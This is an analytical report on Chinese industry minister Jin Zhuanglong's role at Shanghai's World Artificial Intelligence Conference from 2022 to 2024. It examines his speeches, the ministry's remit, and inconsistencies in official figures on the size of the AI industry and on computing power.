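# Jin Zhuanglong at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 2022 to 2024

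## The conference, the industry ministry and Jin Zhuanglong's time as minister

Jin Zhuanglong headed China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees manufacturing, telecoms and electronics, from July 2022 to April 2025. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai, was held three times in that period. Jin addressed the first of these by video on 1 September 2022. In 2023 a vice-minister, Xu Xiaolan, spoke for the ministry. At the opening on 4 July 2024, Jin appeared on stage with Gerd Müller, head of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), to launch a centre for AI in manufacturing. UNIDO's *WAIC 2024* (2024), an account of the ceremony, mentions speeches by Müller and Premier Li Qiang but none by Jin. The 2022 address, given in his first weeks as minister, is therefore the only one that is certainly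 his.

### The conference

WAIC, which began in 2018, is a trade fair with a policy forum attached. Companies exhibit, officials speak at an opening ceremony, and researchers and executives meet in side forums. The fifth edition, in 2022, ran for three days, according to China Daily's *Major AI conference kicks off in Shanghai* (2022), and Jin praised it in his address as a platform for exchange within the AI industry.

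The Chinese Academy of Engineering's *World Artificial Intelligence Congress opens in Shanghai* (2022) describes a largely industrial and municipal occasion. Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng, spoke at the World Expo Centre. The organisers announced exemplary uses of AI, the winners of the conference's SAIL awards, and applications of the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds. The academy was one of the hosts that year, and nearly 30 of its members attended.

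The conference gradually took on a diplomatic role. At the 2023 event, UNIDO founded AIM-Global, an alliance to promote AI in industry. The larger change came in 2024, when the event took the name World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Nine bodies hosted it. UNIDO lists the Ministry of Foreign Affairs first, ahead of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency), the ministries of education, of science and technology, and of industry and information technology, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the Shanghai government. Li Qiang, who was Shanghai's party secretary when the conference began and became premier in 2023, spoke at the opening. About 1,000 people attended, including the president of Brazil's supreme court and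 Dilma Rousseff, president of the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded. The organisers released a Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance at the ceremony.

"High-level meeting" is the diplomatic term for a gathering of ministers and their superiors. China convened this one and chose the guests; it was not a session of a standing body with members and votes. The exhibition and business forums continued alongside it, and the 2026 edition still used the double title.

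In 2022 the head of MIIT could speak for Beijing at what was mainly an industry event. By 2024 the premier was giving the keynote, and the foreign ministry could also claim responsibility for governance. That may fully explain why UNIDO's account mentions no speech by Jin, though nobody involved has explained the omission.

### What the ministry controls

MIIT, which the government created in 2008, has a very wide remit. Bloomberg's *China abruptly replaces tech czar behind AI and chip push* (2025) lists heavy industry, cars, telecoms and electronics, with problems ranging from chipmaking to overcapacity in electric vehicles. Caixin's *China Names New MIIT Head After Corruption Probe of Predecessor* (2022) adds the internet and big data. AI affects nearly all of these areas, so the ministry is involved in it.

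MIIT has the most power in industrial policy. It draws up plans for whole sectors and approves investment projects in industry, communications and information technology. With the finance ministry, it also manages the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, through which the state buys stakes in chip companies. A government reorganisation in 2023 moved the planning of high-tech industry and the supervision of high-tech zones from the science ministry to MIIT.

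MIIT's role in computing infrastructure comes from regulating telecoms. It oversees the three state carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which are also large builders of data centres, and it licenses companies that sell data-centre services. It shares responsibility for computing infrastructure with the NDRC, which plans where the national computing hubs go.

Standards are the least visible of MIIT's powers. A technical standard can specify how a laboratory tests an AI system, or what format machines from different makers use to exchange data. MIIT supervises product standards in its industries but leaves much of the drafting to institutes under it, mainly the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank that also compiles many of the statistics ministers quote.

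Other bodies handle other areas of AI policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, governs what AI services may show the public. It led the drafting of the rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. These require providers to keep illegal content out of their systems' answers, and to undergo a security assessment if their service can sway public opinion. The science ministry funds research and leads on research ethics. The foreign ministry handles AI at the United Nations and in talks with other governments. These responsibilities overlap. MIIT signed the 2023 rules alongside the CAC and five other agencies, and it has some authority over network security. At a press briefing before the 2025 conference, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, an official from the NDRC's high-technology department and one from MIIT's science and technology department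 took questions alongside city officials (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025).

So an industry minister at WAIC has a fairly predictable list of subjects: the size of the industry, the use of AI in factories, chips and data centres, and technical standards. He would normally leave censorship, research ethics and treaties to colleagues. Jin's writing elsewhere fits this list. *Fully Implement the Spirit of the 20th Party Congress*, his long article on "new industrialization" (the government's name for upgrading manufacturing with digital technology), argued for tying technological innovation, digitalisation and industrial upgrading more closely together. The pattern continued after his time as minister. In July 2026 another vice-minister, Ke Jixin, spoke for MIIT at the conference's main forum. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026)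 reports that he called AI a "key variable" in economic growth and promised coordinated breakthroughs in algorithms, computing and data. If an industry minister doesn't mention the risk of losing control of AI, the omission is therefore weak evidence about what he thinks of it, because raising the subject was not his job.

The least precise term in the ministry's speeches is "core AI industry", the official category for firms whose main products are AI technologies. It includes a company that sells image-recognition software to factories, but not a carmaker that uses the software to inspect welds. Whether a total covers only the core industry or related industries too can change it tenfold. When the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI plan in 2017, it set targets for 2030 of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core industry and more than 10 trillion for related industries. The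 core category also has no fixed boundary. Whoever compiles the figure decides whether to include makers of chips or robots, for example, so two totals for the same year can differ without either being wrong.

Policy makes it even harder to tell where the AI industry ends. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), adopted three weeks after the 2022 conference, aim for the "deep integration" of AI with the economy, daily life and urban governance. If such a policy works, a larger share of a country's AI activity takes place in firms that the core figure leaves out.

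"Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for an AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot, that is trained on very large amounts of data and serves many purposes. It is broader than the English "large language model" because it also covers systems that produce images or video. Jin gave his video address three months before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the term became central to Chinese policy only after that release.

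"Computing power" (算力) means the capacity of data centres to run calculations. Chinese officials give it in EFLOPS, and one EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations a second on numbers with a decimal point. A chip works much faster if it stores each number with fewer digits, and halving this precision typically at least doubles the rate. A national total therefore means little unless the precision is known, and it measures installed capacity, which may be idle.

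### Jin's career and removal

Jin came to the ministry from aerospace. Born in 1964, he studied missile design at Beihang University in Beijing, joined the Shanghai Aerospace Bureau as a technician in 1989 and was running it by 1998. In 2008 he became general manager of the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), the state company that builds the C919 airliner, and from 2012 to 2017 he was its chairman. He then became executive deputy director of the office of the party's commission on military-civilian integration. The commission exists to move technology and production capacity between civilian companies and the armed forces.

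His experience suited the post, although it had not made him a specialist in AI. He had managed one of the state's largest industrial projects, and he knew the defence industry, which MIIT supervises through a subordinate agency.

On 28 July 2022 the authorities announced that they were investigating the industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, who Bloomberg later reported had taken bribes. The next day Jin became secretary of the ministry's Leading Party Members Group, as Luo reported in *Two ministries welcome new heads* (2022). The group is the Communist Party committee that takes the ministry's main decisions, and its secretary is usually in charge of the ministry, whatever other titles he holds.

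Becoming minister requires a separate step, in which the premier nominates a candidate and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee votes. Xinhua's *Top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2022) dates the vote on Jin to 2 September 2022, one day after the conference opened. When his video played in Shanghai, he was running the ministry but was not yet minister, so China Daily was correct to call him its "head".

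When the new premier, Li Qiang, formed his cabinet in March 2023, he nominated Jin and the science minister to stay on. DW's *China*, a report on the new cabinet, took this continuity as a sign of how important both posts were to China's competition with the West. Jin was therefore minister under Li at the 2023 and 2024 conferences.

Jin stopped appearing in public at the end of 2024. Firstpost's *China minister behind country's tech superpower status missing for 2 months* (2025) dates his last appearance to 27 December, when he chaired a meeting praising Xi Jinping's ideas on new industrialization. On 28 February 2025 the ministry announced that Li Lecheng, until then governor of Liaoning province, had taken over as party secretary, which Ma also reported in *Li Lecheng appointed Party secretary of MIIT* (2025). The ministry gave no reason, and Bloomberg wrote that day that it was unclear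 whether corruption was involved.

Jin remained minister in name for two more months. As in 2022, the party post changed hands first and the state title followed. Li Lecheng became minister on 30 April, as Ouyang reported in *Li Lecheng appointed minister of MIIT* (2025). Jin's term therefore has two end dates, and histories of the ministry differ over which to give. Both fall before the 2025 conference in July.

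The official explanation did not come until 29 October 2026. That day, at the end of a four-day meeting in Beijing, the party's Central Committee approved the disciplinary commission's report on Jin and confirmed the Politburo's earlier decision to expel him. Xinhua's *受权发布丨中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), the meeting's official communiqué, gives the grounds as 严重违纪违法, "serious violations of discipline and law". This standard phrase can cover bribery as well as political offences, and the communiqué gives no details. Sina's *工信部原党组书记、部长金壮龙被开除党籍处分* (2026), a short report on the expulsion, adds only that Jin had been a member of the Central Committee.

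Jin was one of 34 people listed in the communiqué, 18 under the disciplinary commission's reports and 16 under those of the military commission. All but one lost their party membership, a record number according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026). They included Zhang Youxia, once China's highest-ranking general, and Wang Xiangxi. Wang had become party chief of the emergency management ministry on the same day in July 2022 that Jin took over MIIT, and the legislature made both men ministers in the same session. Supporters of the purge credit it with cleaner government, while some analysts think Xi is clearing the way to extend his rule at the party congress due in 2027.

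During 2025 some observers connected Jin's disappearance with investigations in the defence industry, where he had spent much of his career. The communiqué does not confirm this or link his expulsion to AI policy or the Shanghai conference. His successor, Li Lecheng, also served only briefly, leaving to become party secretary of Anhui province in September 2026, and the ministry has had no minister since 6 November.

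## September 2022: Jin's video address and the figures in it

Very little of what Jin said on 1 September 2022 is on record. The fullest account is *The 5th World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Wang, 2022), a China Daily report on the opening day that quotes Jin twice and paraphrases the rest in under a hundred words. No Chinese text of the speech has been found, either from the ministry or from a newspaper. Every point therefore comes from one reporter's English summary, and there is no way to tell whether Jin didn't mention a topic or Wang omitted it.

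### What Jin said

In one of the two quotations, Jin called Shanghai "the center of China's innovative AI development". Such praise for a host city is customary, but figures from city officials supported it. The mayor claimed that Shanghai had about a third of the nation's specialised AI talent, and the head of the city's economic commission said that its AI workforce had grown from 100,000 to 180,000 since 2018.

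In the other quotation, Jin said that China had created a complete industrial system for AI, that the core industry had passed 400 billion yuan, and that more than 3,000 enterprises worked in it.

The rest of the address is reported in paraphrase. Jin said AI was becoming a driving force for technology, industrial upgrading and productivity, and was an important part of the digital economy. He said MIIT would grasp the characteristics of AI's development, keep to opening-up and cooperation, and coordinate development and safety, in order to integrate AI deeply with the "real economy", the official term for the production of goods and services as opposed to finance and speculation.

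Little in Jin's address was new. Ten weeks earlier his predecessor, Xiao Yaqing, had addressed the World Intelligence Congress, a similar event in Tianjin. According to China Electronics News (2022), a newspaper under the ministry, Xiao gave the same two figures. He also cited Xi Jinping's instruction to treat AI as the force behind leaps in technology, industrial upgrading and higher productivity. Jin's sentence on AI as a driving force lists the same three aims in the same order, and both men spoke of grasping AI's characteristics. Jin was only five weeks into the job, so officials below them most likely wrote both speeches from the same material. The address is therefore good evidence of the ministry's line in 2022, but not of Jin's own opinions.

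In the two reports, Xiao's speech was also more specific than Jin's. Xiao listed technical innovation, ethics, training and security as fields for international cooperation. The reports give no field or partner for Jin's "opening-up and cooperation", though a full text might well include them.

AI's integration with the real economy was far from complete, especially in the factories for which MIIT is responsible. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, published an analysis of the technology partnerships of 2,200 core AI firms in 2021. About 77% of these partnerships were with service businesses and 23% with industry, a category that includes construction, mining and power. Electronics and cars accounted for more than half of the partnerships in manufacturing. The analysts counted partnerships and not money, so a small trial counted as much as a large contract, but the gap between services and industry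 is too large for that alone to explain.

Wang's summary contains nothing on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video. The subject did come up at the conference. Ye (2022), who covered the closing ceremony for a Shanghai newspaper, listed generative AI and "trustworthy AI" among the forum topics. TechNode's *Exploring WAIC 2022* (2022) reported that Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, told the conference that AI was turning published articles into videos at a tenth of the cost of human work. Still, the organisers had built that year's theme around the metaverse, and three months before ChatGPT's release, few people would have expected an industry minister to single out generative AI.

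### "Coordinating development and safety"

The formula 统筹发展和安全 predates Jin's speech and was not coined for AI. Xi used it in his report to the October 2017 party congress, calling it a major principle of the party's rule. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 has a part under that heading, covering grain, energy, finance, industrial accidents and public order. The phrase also appears among similar principles in the opening paragraph of the National Bureau of Statistics' *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), the yearly communiqué on the Chinese economy.

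An official who speaks of coordinating development and safety commits his ministry to very little. The phrase rules out pursuing growth with no thought of danger, or being so cautious that growth stops, but it doesn't establish which goal takes priority or how to settle a conflict between them. If a carmaker wanted to sell a driver-assistance system that no laboratory had yet tested, a ministry could approve the sale or hold it back, and in either case say that it had coordinated development and safety.

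China Daily translated 安全 as "safety", but the Chinese word also means "security", and Jin may have meant either or both. "Safety" makes an English reader think of accidents and machines that behave in unintended ways. For MIIT, the word applies at least as naturally to a network that attackers can't break into or a chip supply that no foreign government can cut off. The day before Jin's address, the American chipmaker Nvidia had disclosed that the US government now required a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

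Jin named no risk, test or rule in the reported speech. He could have cited the rules on recommendation algorithms that MIIT had signed with the internet regulator and two other agencies. Those rules took effect in March 2022 and require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations. One sentence about them would have given the formula some content. But Wang's summary is so short that it shows at most that the reporter found nothing of the kind worth passing on.

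### The 400 billion yuan

Jin said that the industry had already passed 400 billion yuan. The State Council had wanted the core industry to exceed 150 billion by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025, and to reach 1 trillion by 2030. *2020中国人工智能产业白皮书*, a white paper by the consultancy iiMedia Research, also forecast more than 400 billion for 2025. If Jin's figure was right, China had met its 2025 target three years early.

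That is hard to accept at face value. Miao Wei, who was minister before Xiao, told WAIC in July 2020 that the core industry had exceeded 51 billion yuan as of late 2019, with more than 2,600 firms, according to China Daily's *Quotable quotes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2020). Between Miao's figures and Jin's, the industry's value rose almost eightfold while the number of firms rose by about 15%, so the average value per firm would have risen from 20 million yuan to 133 million. If this growth were real, the industry would have had to more than double every year for two and a half years, almost entirely within existing companies.

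A vice-minister, Wang Zhijun, repeated Miao's number in September 2020, so it was not a misprint (Xinhua, *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019*, 2020).

The best evidence that the definition changed comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's think tank. Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds US$40bil in 2020* (2021) reports that CAICT, at WAIC in 2021, put the industry at $43.4 billion for 2020, up 15% from 2019. That implies about $38 billion for 2019, but Miao's figure for that year was $7.3 billion. Two bodies under one minister were thus defining the industry so differently that one total was about five times the other.

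CAICT's total for 2020 comes to roughly 300 billion yuan, so growth to 400 billion by mid-2022 would be unremarkable. Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021) gives a similar trade-body figure of 325.1 billion yuan for 2020, up 16.7%. Unlike Miao's figure, Jin's is consistent with these totals.

The switch may have come in stages. In a speech in November 2020, another vice-minister, Liu Liehong, gave a figure of 77 billion yuan for the first half of that year alone, 50% more than Miao's figure for 2019. Doubling the half-year figure gives 154 billion, just above the State Council's target for 2020. China Daily's *China at the forefront of AI adoption* (2020), which published the speech, printed the number of firms as 260, presumably with a zero missing.

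The change of definition is an inference, because the ministry doesn't appear to have announced one. CAICT also spoke of the "AI industry" and Miao of "core industries", so they may have meant to measure different things from the start. But the inference seems safe, because if CAICT's figure of 15% growth in 2020 was even roughly right, the industry could not plausibly have grown eightfold by mid-2022.

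Local figures suggest the same. At the ceremony where Jin's video played, Shanghai's mayor said the city's larger AI companies had produced more than 300 billion yuan in 2021. Neighboring Zhejiang province reported 388.7 billion yuan of operating income for its AI enterprises that year, according to China Daily's *2022 Zhejiang Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Report released* (2022). Together they come to nearly 690 billion yuan, far more than Jin gave for the whole country. Local governments evidently counted more companies, or more of each company's business.

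Counts of firms vary even more widely. In August 2020, when the ministry's count was 2,600, a commercial database showed nearly 950,000 companies with business in AI, robots, cloud computing and related fields, according to Xinhua's *China sees 210,000 new AI-related enterprises* (2020).

### The series up to 2026

Officials have continued to quote the two numbers together. Vice-Minister Xu Xiaolan did so at WAIC in 2023 (Wang, *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*, 2023). The ministry gave a first total for 2025 at its annual work conference (Xinhua, *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025*, 2025), and Vice-Minister Zhang Yunming gave a higher one within a month, according to China Daily. The minister, Li Lecheng, confirmed the higher figure in March (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025*, 2026). Ke Jixin repeated Li's numbers at WAIC in July 2026, according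 to Webull, a brokerage's news feed.

| Announced | By | Core industry, yuan | Firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, WAIC | Miao Wei | over 51 billion (2019) | over 2,600 | China Daily |
| November 2020 | Liu Liehong | 77 billion (first half of 2020) | printed as 260 | China Daily |
| June 2022 | Xiao Yaqing | over 400 billion | over 3,000 | China Electronics News |
| September 2022, WAIC | Jin Zhuanglong | over 400 billion | over 3,000 | China Daily |
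| July 2023, WAIC | Xu Xiaolan | 500 billion | over 4,300 | Wang |
| December 2025 | MIIT work conference | over 1 trillion (2025) | not given | Xinhua |
| January 2026 | Zhang Yunming | over 1.2 trillion (2025, expected) | over 6,000 | China Daily |
| March 2026 | Li Lecheng | over 1.2 trillion (2025) | over 6,200 | Xinhua |
| July 2026, WAIC | Ke Jixin | over 1.2 trillion | over 6,200 | Webull |

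In the ten months between Jin's figures and Xu's, the value rose by 25% and the number of firms by 43%, the reverse of the earlier pattern. This could reflect a wave of start-ups or a looser count. Beijing had 1,048 core AI firms in October 2022, 29% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Industry Ranks First in Five Aspects Nationwide* (2023). That implies about 3,600 firms nationwide, roughly midway between the totals in the two speeches, which suggests that the rise was at least gradual.

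The series then seems to break a second time. In June 2024, *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) reported 578.4 billion yuan for 2023, up 13.9%. That implies 508 billion for 2022, which agrees well with Xu. But CAICT's industry survey, *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026), gives more than 900 billion for 2024, up 24%. That implies about 726 billion for 2023, a quarter more than the figure published at the time. Beijing officials were apparently still using a lower national total in mid-2025. *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) valued the city's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan for 2024 and called this half the country's, which makes the national figure about 700 billion.

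These breaks strongly affect growth rates. The average growth of 69% a year from Miao's 51 billion to 1.2 trillion six years later is meaningless because the definition changed in between. From 500 billion in 2022, the industry grew to 2.4 times its size in three years, or 34% a year. The published yearly rates are 13.9% for 2023, 24% for 2024, and 40% for 2025, the last a CAICT estimate in Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). Compounding them gives growth of about 26% a year, so the industry slightly less than doubled. The compounded rate is probably the most reliable, since whoever calculates a yearly rate ought to use one definition for both years. Even so, most of the totals are minimums ("over 400 billion"), and officials quote "scale" without saying whether they mean revenue, output or value added.

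China's AI industry has grown fast since Jin's speech by any measure, but its size is much less certain. A second institute under the ministry counted 4.77 trillion yuan for the "AI core sector" in 2025, four times the ministry's own figure, according to Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*. China has passed the State Council's 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan years early, as it did the 2025 target, but in both cases the count may be wider than the one the planners had in mind in 2017.

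Statisticians are still working on the definition of the core AI industry. The abstract *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026) describes a method on trial at provincial level. It includes every company in sectors that belong wholly to AI, then adds companies from other sectors through automated screening and the judgement of government departments. The second step can greatly affect the total, because a single large electronics company can change it. CAICT has led the drafting of two industry standards, one to define the sector and the other to identify AI companies.

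CAICT's breakdown for 2025 also bears on Jin's main promise, the integration of AI with the real economy. Applications made up 55% of the industry and grew by 22%. The foundational segment, or infrastructure, made up 38% and grew by 59%, while models and software frameworks made up 7% and almost tripled. Infrastructure therefore accounted for about half of the year's growth and applications for about a third. A country could add a great deal to the industry's total by building data centres, even if its factories didn't use them. Adoption is a more direct measure of integration. Li Lecheng said in March 2026 that more than 30% of manufacturers with a turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025, but he didn't say how much use counts as adoption.

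## 2023 and 2024: the ministry on large models, computing power and standards

Ten months after Jin's video address, large models dominated the conference. At the opening on 6 July 2023, speakers from Huawei, Microsoft and Tesla discussed language models and robots, and new industry groups formed to share training text and assess models (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai*, 2023). Vice-Minister Xu Xiaolan spoke for MIIT.

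### Xu Xiaolan's plan for a chain from chips to models

Wang, in the China Securities Journal, gives the fullest summary of Xu's speech. Xu counted AI chips, development frameworks and general-purpose large models among the industry's recent achievements. She said the ministry's "main line" would be the integration of AI with the real economy, as Jin had promised in 2022. She added a technical programme: more research, faster adaptation of hardware and software to each other, and a complete industrial chain from AI chips through algorithm frameworks to large models.

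The chip, at the bottom of this chain, does the arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The framework, one level up, is the software engineers use to build and train a model. An engineer describes the model in a fairly short program, and the framework breaks this down into basic operations, works out how to adjust the model after each error, and divides the work among many chips. The best-known frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, come from the American companies Meta and Google. Baidu and Huawei have built Chinese ones, PaddlePaddle and MindSpore. The chips and framework together produce the large model, and applications such as a chatbot or a system for inspecting welds run on top of it.

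Before a framework can use a new chip, somebody has to write a version of each basic operation that suits the chip's memory and circuits. If one is missing, the model fails to run or that step runs on a slower general-purpose processor. Nvidia has been building such software since 2007 under the name CUDA, and most AI developers write for it, directly or through a framework. A rival chip with the same nominal speed may therefore be much slower in practice.

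Adaptation mattered so much to the ministry because Chinese companies were losing access to American chips, and a company that replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's must also replace or rewrite much of the software beneath its models. The licence requirement that Nvidia disclosed the day before Jin's address became part of much broader US export controls in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower chips for China, but Washington restricted those too in October 2023, three months after Xu spoke.

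Common interfaces reduce the work of adapting chips to frameworks. If ten chipmakers each have to adapt to five frameworks, there are fifty pairings to maintain, but if all of them use one shared interface, there are only fifteen connections. No single company has much reason to pay for that interface, so it makes sense for a ministry to organise it. CAICT's *人工智能发展报告（2024年）* (2024), an annual report on AI by the ministry's think tank, describes a further difficulty. Developers now train models on very large groups of chips, which need fast links between them and frameworks that can spread the calculation efficiently, so a chip that works well alone may still be a poor choice for training.

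Xu almost certainly meant a complete chain that China could supply itself, because one that depended on Nvidia would have been of little use to the ministry. But Wang's summary does not include the word "domestic", and the conference did not exclude foreign technology. One of the five SAIL awards announced at the same ceremony went to the AI engine in a phone chip by Qualcomm, an American company. Another went to COMAC, the aircraft maker that Jin used to run, for software that simulates airflow over a wing. The summary gives no deadline, budget or target for the share of Chinese chips.

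Parts of such a chain were on show at the 2024 conference. Xinhua's China Securities Journal reported that Intellifusion, a Shenzhen company, was exhibiting a device that ran the company's own large model on its own chip, made in China on a 14-nanometre process. Hygon, which designs processors, had gathered more than 3,000 partners to adapt products to its chips. These are examples of the integration Xu described, but Intellifusion's device was for running models on site, which takes far less computing power than training a leading one. Adapting products to existing chips lets companies get more out of those chips but doesn't help factories make better ones.

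### Whether Jin spoke at the 2024 conference

Jin was on stage on 4 July 2024 to launch UNIDO's AI centre with Gerd Müller. It is less clear whether he also gave a speech, but most of the evidence suggests he did not.

Like the account by UNIDO's Shanghai office, four others mention no speech by Jin. UNIDO's headquarters (2024) names Li Qiang, Müller and Dilma Rousseff "and others", so its list is incomplete. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) quotes Müller, Shanghai's party secretary Chen Jining, and Dai Bing, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations. Zhu's Shanghai Daily report, *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (2024), names Chen, two prominent engineers and the founder of the AI company MiniMax. The China Securities Journal's full page on the conference quotes mainly executives and investors.

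The Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website, quoted the science minister, Yin Hejun, as saying that AI must always be subject to human oversight. A keynote by the industry minister at the same event would probably also have been mentioned somewhere.

A speech at one of the forums is harder to rule out. Besides the opening and a plenary session, the programme had three main forums, on global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality. The industrial forum would have suited Jin best, but one of his vice-ministers, Shan Zhongde, was also in Shanghai and met Müller there, so the ministry could have sent him instead. Jin was at a press conference in Beijing on 5 July, though the forums ran until the 6th. No forum speech by Jin is known, but he could still have made a few welcoming remarks that only the ministry's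 own publications carried.

The centre did go ahead. It grew out of UNIDO's alliance, AIM-Global, and its task is to pass on industrial AI technology and good practice to developing countries. By August 2025 it had opened premises in Minhang district, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global AI cooperation hub opens at Grand NeoBay* (2025), which calls it the first international institution under the UN framework dedicated to AI cooperation. The "opening-up and cooperation" in Jin's 2022 address now had a named partner, although he had left office by the time the premises opened.

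### Jin's statements outside the conference

The sources for Jin's position on large models come from outside WAIC. The People's Daily published an interview with him on 10 January 2024, and his ministry published his signed article on new industrialization on 28 February. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has translated both. *Constructing a Modern Industrial System Centered on Advanced Manufacturing* (2024) is its translation of the interview, much of which matches the article word for word. Officials probably prepared the two from one draft, so, like the 2022 address, they are better evidence of the ministry's position than of Jin's private opinions, although he put his name to both.

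In the article, Jin wrote that China had missed the first three industrial revolutions, in steam, electricity and computing, and had been left backward and open to attack. He said AI was leading the fourth and China must not miss it. He placed the country in the world's top tier in AI overall and listed its advantages as plentiful data, many places to try the technology, a huge home market, strong demand from manufacturers and good digital infrastructure. He did not list advanced chips. Elsewhere in the article, he admitted to "conspicuous shortcomings" in core technologies and accused the United States of constraining and suppressing China's advanced manufacturing.

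Jin's main claim about large models was that their use in industrial production would decide the next stage. He called this one focus of the technology in the interview, then the most important one in the article, where he also described it as a field of "very fierce international competition". (CSIS's translation uses "large language model" here, but Jin used the broader Chinese term, 大模型.) He wanted the state to coordinate general-purpose models with industry-specific ones, and to work on supply and demand together so that factories would want the models developers were building.

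PortGPT, described in the China Securities Journal's coverage of the 2024 conference, is a specialised model of this sort. Huawei, the AI company CloudWalk and several port operators developed it together, and CloudWalk has used it in a system for the port of Tianjin. Exhibitors at the conference showed about a hundred large models, which also supported the case for coordination. Baidu's Robin Li said that this "war of a hundred models" had wasted a lot of computing power, though he thought it had also helped China to catch up. His second point is a fair objection to Jin's approach, because a ministry that picked a few developers early might have saved electricity but backed the wrong ones.

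Jin was franker about adoption. Small and medium-sized firms make up more than 90% of Chinese enterprises, he wrote, and about 80% of them were still at an early, exploratory stage of going digital. They were unwilling or afraid to change, or didn't know how. He proposed trials in selected cities and cheaper products designed for small firms. At the press conference on 5 July 2024, China Electronics News reported, he added a target of digitally upgrading all of the "little giants" by 2027. These are about 12,000 small firms that the state has singled out as leaders in their niches. Such an upgrade is a much earlier step than using a large model in a factory, since a model can't learn from production records that a company still keeps on paper.

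Jin wanted to build 5G networks and computing capacity "moderately ahead" of demand. Telecoms ministries have long favoured this approach because companies don't develop services for a network that doesn't exist yet. Building early is riskier with AI data centres, since chips go out of date within a few years and capacity left unused for too long loses much of its value.

Security appears throughout the article, nearly always meaning protection against outsiders or shortages. Jin called for supply chains that are "independently controllable, safe, and reliable", and for better protection of industrial data. He also repeated the formula 统筹发展和安全, crediting it to Xi. CSIS translates it as "integrate development and security". China Daily had used "safety" in 2022, but "security" is clearly the better choice in an article about supply chains and American pressure. Jin also urged officials to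 watch for risks from disruptive technology, by which he meant the danger that a competitor might overtake China's leading industries. Neither text discusses AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend.

His remarks on AI at the July press conference were more general. He told reporters that AI was profoundly changing how people work and live, and that the ministry would encourage companies to move early and keep investing. China Electronics News does not mention the Shanghai conference, which he had attended the day before.

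### The computing-power plan

In October 2023 MIIT and five other agencies issued an action plan for computing infrastructure. They wanted China to have more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, coming from "intelligent" computing. This means chips built for AI, as opposed to ordinary processors and supercomputers.

| Reported | By | Measure | EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
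| October 2023 | MIIT and five agencies | all computing power, target for 2025 | over 300 |
| July 2024 | Zhao Zhiguo, MIIT's chief engineer | all computing power | 230 |
| January 2026 | Zhang Yunming | intelligent computing power in 2025 | 1,590 |
| July 2026 | Ke Jixin | intelligent computing power | 2,185 |

Zhao gave his figure at Jin's press conference. Zhang's comes from China Daily (2026) and Ke's from Webull.

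The figures can't show that China beat its target for AI capacity fifteen times over, though they appear to. Zhang's total for AI chips alone is almost seven times the total Zhao had given for all kinds of computer eighteen months earlier. Data centres grew quickly in that time, but the ministry more likely changed its unit of measurement, as it seems to have done with the size of the AI industry.

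A difference in numerical precision could account for all of it. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers when it uses its special circuits for AI, which is sixteen times as many. If the planners in 2023 were counting at 32 bits and Zhang at 16, then 1,590 EFLOPS would be roughly the 105 they had asked for. This is only a conjecture, because none of the reports gives the precision, and Chinese chips have different ratios. But without knowing the precision, we cannot compare the later figures with the target. A fair test would need the 2025 total on the old basis. To meet the target, that total had to grow by 30% from Zhao's 230 EFLOPS in eighteen months, which seems easily achievable.

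Zhang's and Ke's figures are easier to compare because both men spoke of intelligent computing power and represented the same ministry. The total rose by 37% in the half year or so between the two figures. At that pace it would nearly double in a year.

### The 2024 standards guideline

Two days before the 2024 conference opened, MIIT published *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), a guideline on AI standards that it had drawn up with three other agencies. Its numerical targets for 2026 are more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and participation in drafting more than 20 international standards.

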